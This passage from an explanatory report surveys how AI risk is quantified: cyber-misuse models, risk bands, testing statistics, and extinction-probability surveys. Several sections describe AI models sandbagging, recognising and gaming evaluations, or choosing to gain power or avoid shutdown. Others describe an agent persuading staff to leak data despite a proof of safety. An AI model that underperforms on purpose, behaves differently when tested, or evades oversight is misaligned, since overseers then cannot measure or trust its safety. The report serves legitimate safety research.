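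The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI. Analysts base the estimate on crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and an expert reviews the result. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch large errors, though it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right. The data are also poor, because criminals don't publish their failures and companies often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputation.

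The analyst measures AI ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers give to many AI models. SaferAI's cyber researchers looked at two dozen benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 security puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests skill at deceiving people, which many attacks depend on.

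No data link a benchmark score to real crime, so the fifth step relies on expert elicitation. The analyst picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, the analyst asks experts how likely a criminal group with an AI model would be to succeed at this stage if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then answer again. Their answers produce a curve linking benchmark performance to each number in the formula. Analysts can use the curve for models that do not exist yet, which they could not do with an experiment on current models.

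Experts are unsure of all these numbers. For each, they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The analyst turns each answer into a curve that shows which values the expert finds most likely. In a method called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then picks one value at random from each curve, with likelier values coming up more often, and multiplies them. It might pick 130 groups, 15 attacks per group, a 6% chance of success and $250,000 of damage, which gives an expected yearly loss of about $29 million. The next set of values might give $40 million. If the computer does this 10,000 times and 1,000 of the results exceed $100 million, the analyst would report a 10% probability that the expected yearly loss is above $100 million.

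Simply multiplying the best guesses would give a misleading answer. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a curve with this average:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here *a* is the lowest value on the curve, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. If the most likely damage is $200,000 and the curve runs from $100,000 to $900,000, the average damage is $300,000. An analyst who used the most likely value instead would underestimate the average by a third.

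The simulation covers the experts' uncertainty about the average year (epistemic uncertainty), but not random variation from one year to the next. A 10% probability that the *expected* loss exceeds $100 million therefore does not mean a 10% chance of losing that much next year. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total if a few enormous attacks cause much of the damage, as a few giant accidents did in nuclear power. They recommend modelling such extremes separately.

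### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They range from amateurs sending phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, to states spying on foreign governments. In between are sabotage of infrastructure and several kinds of crime, including ransomware, where a gang locks a company's files and demands payment.

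The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. Each expert had to estimate ten numbers at five levels of AI ability, give ranges and reasons for all 50 estimates, and then revise them after the discussion. A single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They also used the simulated experts for the ransomware scenario to compare their answers with those of the human experts.

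The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, simulated figures that were 70% lower for attackers, attempts and damage would make the total about 37 times lower. In the actual comparison, the humans' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk were in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates.

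Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The humans disagreed widely about quantities, and more so for more capable AI. One gave a figure one-third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes expected less help from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, although their instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too.

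With AI as capable as it was in October 2025, the expected loss rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose the most for phishing by amateurs, but that result deserves caution because the simulated experts had to infer an AI model's skill at deception from benchmarks that test hacking.

The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The reason the simulated experts gave was that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues think part of the fall comes from the arithmetic, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. In the earlier damage example, narrowing the range to between $100,000 and $300,000 would cut the average from $300,000 to $200,000 without changing the best guess, so a fall of this kind is not evidence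 that AI makes anyone safer.

In some scenarios AI raised the risk mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly by making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. This is a reason to model the whole chain, since a test of an AI's hacking skill would not show how many people will use the AI for attacks.

The researchers also modelled a "saturated" case, in which AI can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. The estimated losses were much higher than with the AI of October 2025, when the best models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Cybench scores had risen quickly, from 12.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024. AI has advanced a great deal since October 2025, and Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 that models were increasingly reaching the top of benchmarks. For late 2026, the saturated case is probably the better guide, at least where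 the estimates depend on Cybench.

The curve from benchmark to risk ends at the hardest task, so it gives the same estimate for a model that can only just solve that task and for one that is far more capable. Once AI models can solve it, analysts need harder benchmarks and another round of elicitation, which is the slowest and most expensive part of the method.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but they think the comparisons could help defenders decide where to spend money. Even the comparisons are provisional, because eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts, and the researchers could check the simulated experts against humans only in the ninth.

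### Coarse bands instead of exact figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, PRA for AI, that covers misuse, accidents and loss of control without requiring exact figures. An assessor goes through a long list of an AI system's abilities, areas of knowledge and connections to the outside world, and considers what harm each could make possible, whether the AI does a dangerous task well or a useful task badly. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they accept that covering so much leaves less time for each scenario.

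The project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, suggests AI equivalents of the first failure in an event tree, such as a hostile user getting round a model's safeguards or a model suddenly becoming much more capable.

The assessor then places each scenario in one of nine bands for likelihood, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six bands for severity. Measured in deaths, the severity bands are:

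| Severity | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more |
| Tragic | 20 or more |
| Severe | 700 or more |
| Devastating | 40,000 or more |
| Extreme | 3.5 million or more |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more |

These cut-offs come from multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers and rounding the results (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on). Wisakanto and colleagues wanted steps that grow faster and faster, because harm from AI could spread from a local incident to the whole world.

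Suppose an assessor gives a 50% chance that an AI system has a dangerous ability, a 1% chance that someone would misuse it, and a 1% chance that the misuse would cause a disaster. Multiplying these gives 1 in 20,000, which falls in the band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the last figure were three times too high, the true answer would still fall in that band. The bands make it harder to mistake a rough guess for a measurement, but they do not help if the assessor is wrong by a factor of a hundred, which is quite possible for events that have never happened.

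A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest estimate that someone can justify, to avoid underestimating the risk. The final report shows the highest level in each category. It does not add the scenarios together, so a system with fifty serious scenarios can get the same headline result as a system with one. Readers therefore also need to look at a separate table, which shows how many scenarios fall into each pair of bands.

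### Networks for setting limits

A government or company may mainly want to know whether an AI system raises the risk above a fixed limit, called a risk threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which came out earlier in 2026 than the workshop paper and shares several authors with it, proposes a method for this. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, the method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes.

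Here is a small network with invented numbers. The effect is a serious breach within a year, and the two causes are whether an AI model can find serious software flaws and whether defenders repair flaws quickly.

| Chance of a serious breach | Quick repairs | Slow repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI can find serious flaws | 2% | 10% |
| AI cannot find them | 1% | 3% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI model can find such flaws and a 60% chance of quick repairs. Weighting the four cells by these chances gives a 3.5% risk of a breach. If a test then shows that the model can find the flaws, only the top row applies, and the risk rises to 5.2% (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%). With a 5% limit, the company might have to delay the release. But if defenders can raise the chance of quick repairs to 90%, the risk falls to 2.8%, and the release could go ahead.

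SaferAI also combines its estimates in a Bayesian network, but its cyber study left out how defenders might respond to AI. Including those responses matters when applying a risk limit, because better defences can reduce the risk as much as a weaker AI model would.

The tables grow quickly, however. An effect with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, and an effect with ten needs 1,024, most of which experts would have to guess. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

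### Biological weapons

Biological attacks are much rarer than cybercrime, so analysts have far fewer cases to learn from. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk so far. Analysts can infer little from it about how much risk AI might add.

In *Dual-use AI capabilities and the risk of bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti tries to calculate how much AI adds to the risk of bioterrorism. He starts from a hypothetical test result in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. He then estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic started by a lone attacker. John Halstead and Righetti have made similar estimates for computer worms, programs that spread by copying themselves.

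Analysts can then convert the probability into expected deaths. If, to use invented numbers, such an epidemic had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year without AI and would kill a million people on average, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. If AI doubled the chance, it would add another 1,000. But the analyst learns from the test result only how many more people would have the skill. The analyst also needs to know how many of them would want to start an epidemic, how many would try and how far the disease would spread, which no test of an AI model can measure.

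Researchers can at least measure the effect on skill directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. The result gives no sign of the kind of gain Righetti imagined, but a trial this size could miss a modest gain, and developers have since released much stronger models.

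Trials are better evidence of uplift than benchmark scores because they measure what people do with AI's help. But they are expensive, and each one covers only the models that existed at the time. SaferAI chose benchmarks for that reason, so it has to rely on experts to guess what the scores mean for real attacks.

### How far to trust the totals

Jackson and colleagues drew their conclusions partly from a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought that many current estimates might be lower bounds, because modellers can cover only a small part of what could go wrong. Their argument is convincing for total risk, but the estimate for a single scenario can still be too high. SaferAI, for example, assumed that attackers get round all of an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not adapt, and both assumptions raise its estimates.

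A lower bound on risk can show that an AI system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe. Jackson and colleagues therefore think lower bounds are more useful for comparing safeguards than for setting limits on risk, which requires cautious upper estimates.

Most modellers assume that the numbers in their models are independent of each other, which the workshop's participants thought was rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five numbers form ten pairs and ten numbers form 45, and modellers seldom have data on how any pair is related. SaferAI partly addresses this by asking for the chance of each stage given that the previous one succeeded. But it does not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although better odds would probably attract more criminals.

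Murray and colleagues point to a shared source of error that could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Testers may fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model may deliberately do badly on the test. Either problem would make every estimate based on the benchmark too low, just as the broken log in the earlier example made both safeguards fail together.

Modellers also can't check their estimates against past outcomes, as an insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, because the AI catastrophes these models are meant to help prevent have not happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources give different figures for losses and seldom record whether the attacker used AI. As more criminals adopt AI, it will also become harder to find out what the risk would have been without it.

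Using AI to simulate experts raises a further concern because the estimates of AI's danger then come from AI. Participants feared that more capable models might detect the purpose of the questions and give biased answers. Some still wanted to test the idea because so few people know both AI and the relevant field. Until someone can compare the estimates with real outcomes, agreement between simulated and human experts doesn't show that either group is accurate.

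One partial remedy is to build several models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly loss but show that the same safeguard, out of three, would reduce it most. A decision-maker could choose that safeguard without knowing which estimate was right. The choice could still be wrong if all the models contained the same mistake.

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They reply mainly that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, whereas two people who both call a risk "significant" may mean very different things. For example, the nine human experts in their study differed much more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success, which suggests where better evidence is needed. This is a good reason to publish the numbers, but publishing them does not make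 the total more accurate.

Forecasters can also learn from explicit numbers that turn out to be wrong. One of SaferAI's models predicts that ransomware gangs will each carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. They will have to revise the model if the increase does not appear. Even if it does, they will still have to show that AI caused it, because criminals' methods are changing at the same time as AI models.

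## Can testing show that a dangerous AI failure is rare enough?

AI systems can also cause unintended harm, such as when an agent deletes files its user meant to keep. Developers look for such failures by running a system many times and counting how often it goes wrong. This works well for common failures, but thousands of tests may not turn up any of the rarest and worst ones. The developer then has to work out how strongly those results suggest that such failures are rare.

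Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and each test is an independent random sample of those uses. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

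For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

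After a million clean tests, the limit is 3 failures per million uses. If people use the system a billion times a day, that still allows 3,000 failures a day. Getting the limit down to one a day would take three billion clean tests. For a failure that could kill millions of people, getting the limit down to a 1% chance per year would take about 110 trillion clean tests.

Like the collider limits, the 3,000 is the most that the evidence allows and not a forecast. The true number could be zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked a more direct question: after a clean record, how likely is the system to keep working? For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, they derived this answer:

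chance of no failure in the next *t* uses = n / (n + t)

If the tests are the only evidence, a system that has passed a million of them without a failure has a 50% chance of getting through another million uses without one, and about a 0.1% chance of getting through a billion. A developer may have good reasons to expect better, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than the tests. In one example, an engineer tests a program for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million more without failing. To reach that conclusion, the engineer must have been almost that confident before the test began.

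### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem when software began to control aircraft. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets a probability limit on the order of one in a billion per flight hour for each "catastrophic failure condition", a failure that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The limit applies to each condition separately, and an aircraft has many. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that one particular failure with that probability would have about a 10% chance of occurring in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

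In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similarly rare failure, one with a one in a billion chance of happening during a ten-hour flight. They would have to run one copy of the system for about 1.1 million years on average to see a single failure, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years.

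Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it is found, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. But if the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs take longer to find because testers usually catch the ones that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

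The other shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. AI companies that use one model to check another should expect the same problem, especially if both models learned from similar data.

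Testing has become much faster since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still stood by their basic message but acknowledged that cheap computing allows far more simulated testing. The gain is especially large for chatbots. If 10,000 copies each answer a question every ten seconds, they get through a billion questions in under twelve days. (Agents are slower. If each task takes a day, a billion tasks would keep 10,000 copies busy for 274 years.)

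People can't read a billion answers, so another program has to mark them, and it may miss some dangerous ones. If it detects only half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it never detects a certain kind of dangerous answer, a clean record is no evidence that this kind is rare.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

An ordinary test records only whether the model gave a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely the model was to give one. A chatbot that refuses a request 9,999 times may comply the next time, so even a query that seems to fail has some probability of producing a harmful answer. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that as the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them rises in a regular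 way.

In the researchers' model, the probability for the worst query is 1 in 10ᵏ, and *k* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this example, which uses invented numbers, *k* shrinks by a third each time.

| Number of queries | *k* | Probability for the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
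| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

The researchers fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. They have a reason to expect such a trend from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually high and low values.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts of the risk from the worst query, 72% were that close. A minority missed by far more, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The method tended to overestimate the risk. It gave too low a probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average query.

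Jones and colleagues also forecast how often an AI model would choose to gain power or avoid a shutdown when given different instructions about its job. Those forecasts were more accurate, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not show what it would do as an agent.

The largest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered about a thousand times as many queries as their test. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion uses has to forecast for a million times as many. Jones and colleagues think the method could work at such scales, but they lacked the resources to check. As Butler and Finelli warned about software, a model that predicts common failures well may not predict very rare ones. The forecasts are still useful for deciding what to fix before release, since a developer can act on a warning that is wrong by a factor of ten.

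An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), addresses the much narrower problem of estimating how likely a model is to produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word) when that happens too rarely to observe. Sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because both will almost always give a count of zero. In one approach, Wu and Hilton searched for inputs that produce the token and then corrected for having searched. In another, they recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each recording into two parts and recombined parts from different recordings, which turns a thousand real recordings into a million artificial ones.

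Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, identified weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, the search often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining the recordings tended to overestimate the probability because it treated the two parts as independent. They proposed reaching the rare event in stages. If one sample in ten survives each stage, nine stages reach a one-in-a-billion event, and survival at each stage is common enough to measure.

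In models with one and four layers, this method was more accurate than the best older one, and in a two-layer model the two were almost equally accurate. But when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it erred on the high side, so a safety auditor might reasonably prefer it. The tests covered only tiny models and single tokens. An agent's dangerous mistake may unfold over thousands of tokens, so this research is still far from producing a failure rate for a system in use.

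### When tests do not resemble use

The 3/n rule requires independent tests that resemble real use, and AI tests often meet neither condition. A developer might run 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each and report a million tests without a failure. If failure depends mostly on the prompt, these are closer to 1,000 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in a million.

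Conditions also change once people start using a system. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. For AI models, the gap between test conditions and actual use probably widens with time, because people give more capable models new kinds of work.

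Attackers make the failure rate hard to define. Suppose one request in ten billion gets past a model's safeguards. A million random tests would almost certainly miss it, and at a billion uses a day, ordinary users would come across it about once in ten days. But an attacker who finds it can send it a thousand times and publish it. The number of failures then depends on how hard attackers search, which random testing can't measure. Developers hire people to attack their models before release, but a thousand failed attacks are little evidence of what a cleverer attacker could do. Jones and colleagues' forecasts don't cover this case, because they assume attackers do not adapt to the model.

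AI companies also replace their models within months, and a clean record applies only to the model that produced it. Even a small repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers need a long period of clean running after each fix. They also calculated that if all of a developer's last *n* products met their safety target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten models that met the target, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh misses it. The formula assumes that the new model is like the old ones, but companies usually release a new model because it can do more.

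### Models that recognise a test

Unlike flight software, an AI model might behave differently during a test if it can tell the test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored higher than its predecessors.

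These scores show what models can do when asked, but not whether a model asks itself unprompted if it is being tested, or acts on its conclusion. The evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link in openly available models between recognising a test and behaving differently, though it studied the behaviour in depth in just one model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another finding that models' behaviour changes little when they remark that they are being tested. But it also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

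Statistically, recognition shrinks the number of useful tests. Take the worst case, a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognises a fraction *r* of the tests, the limit on its failure rate in real use becomes:

3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the model recognises 99% of a million tests, only the other 10,000 provide any information. The limit rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000, which allows 300,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. If the model recognises every test, more tests add no information. The developer usually doesn't know *r*, and so doesn't know the true limit either. Most models are probably far from this worst case, but a clean test record cannot show that, because a worst-case model would also produce one.

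Researchers have tried to make tests harder for models to recognise. One method takes a real conversation with an older model, removes the last answer and lets the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that the older model's style still affected how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in tests as it did with real users. The result is encouraging, but the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

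### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those an attacker has yet to find. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a three-part approach based on such proofs, called "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification, provided the world model is right.

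Proofs about software used to be slow and expensive. By late 2026 AI had made them much cheaper, but that removed only some of the objections to them. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a formal description of a product, not to the product in the real world. Programs that check each step of a proof have greatly reduced the danger of mistakes, but they don't make the description match the world. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

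Suppose a company proves that the software around an AI agent can never send data to an address outside an approved list. The proof is useful because no amount of testing could give the same assurance. But the agent could still persuade an employee to copy the data, or send it to an approved address whose owner passes it on. A faulty chip could also break the rule, since the proof assumes that the hardware works. To cover these cases, the company would have to extend the world model to people and machines it does not control.

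Critics of guaranteed safe AI regard this as its main weakness. To prove that an AI system will never help to cause an epidemic, someone would need a formal definition of "help" and a reliable mathematical model of biology and human behaviour. Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete as long as it is cautious, and that engineers can start with narrow tasks such as running part of a power grid. This reply is convincing for narrow tasks but much less so for a general-purpose agent, whose dangers depend largely on how people respond to it. A model cautious enough to allow for every response might rule out almost everything useful.

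Proving anything about the AI model itself is also difficult. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design a system with it in mind. Developers train AI models for performance, not for ease of verification. So for now, proofs are more likely to cover the ordinary software around a model, such as its access controls, than the model's own decisions.

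The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to safety arguments also works for proofs. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the specification leaves out some route to disaster. If it does, suppose the chance of disaster by that route is 1 in 1,000 a year. The total risk is then at least 1 in 100,000 a year, even if the proof is flawless. Making proofs easier to produce does not lower that figure, but improving the specification might.

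The FAA tells aircraft designers to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the failure is not catastrophic. Designers therefore do not rely entirely on showing that failures are rare. An AI company could likewise assume that its model will sometimes do something dangerous, and limit what the model can do without approval. The company would then need evidence that its safeguards will not fail at the same time as the model, which is again hard to get from testing if the model can recognise the tests.

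Littlewood and Strigini thought that when no one can demonstrate that a system meets its required failure rate, society can decline to use the system, use it with limited confidence in its safety, or openly accept a less demanding target. They regarded the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

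## What do published probabilities of extinction from AI measure?

Published probabilities that AI will end humanity come almost entirely from asking people. Models of cyberattacks and long runs of clean tests do not yield such a probability. Many in the field use "P(doom)" to mean a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, cites a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

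### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran one of the most thorough exercises of this kind in 2022. From June to October, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were experts on AI or other dangers. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics in the near future. Participants made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams and revised them. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians (the middle answer in each group):

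| Harm caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

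On extinction by 2100 the AI experts, of whom only about 30 answered, were eight times as worried as the superforecasters.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the best forecasters, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, hoping that this would make them look hard for the right answer. Those who did best at this gave lower probabilities of extinction by 2100 than the rest, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. But this group included only five AI experts, and the superforecasters did well mainly at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community who have often discussed forecasts with each other, so the scores may partly reflect how well they know each other's views.

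The superforecasters' estimates were low partly because they doubted that very capable AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or transform the economy as much as full replacement would. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

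The superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be checked by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three standard AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

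Across all 38 questions in the check, which also covered energy and weapons, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of long-term risks. AI has advanced faster than the superforecasters expected, which weakens one of their reasons for a low estimate, but the check doesn't show whose estimate of the danger is better.

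### A disagreement that argument did not settle

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much. It recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts, whom it found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, which has long worked on existential risk. The groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap does not show how far apart experts usually are. The small change in each group's median after the discussions is more informative.

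Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the cause. Both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, defining it as AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable AI. The concerned group started from the observation that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

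The institute also asked them to find questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Most of the disagreement can therefore remain even after both groups have watched the same events for years.

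### Surveys of researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. The 2023 survey covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median probability for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction was about 5%, according to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* These surveys cover far more people than the tournament, but the respondents spent much less time on their answers. Critics also worry that researchers who fear AI are more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that such questions draw attention away from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes.

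Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The question was not limited to AI. The sample was also selective, since people who think the danger is negligible seldom become leaders in this field. Some well-known individual estimates come from the same community. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

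The two largest new expert exercises of 2026 asked about catastrophes short of extinction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. In May and June 2026, the institute asked panel members how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' main reason for the difference was that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt.

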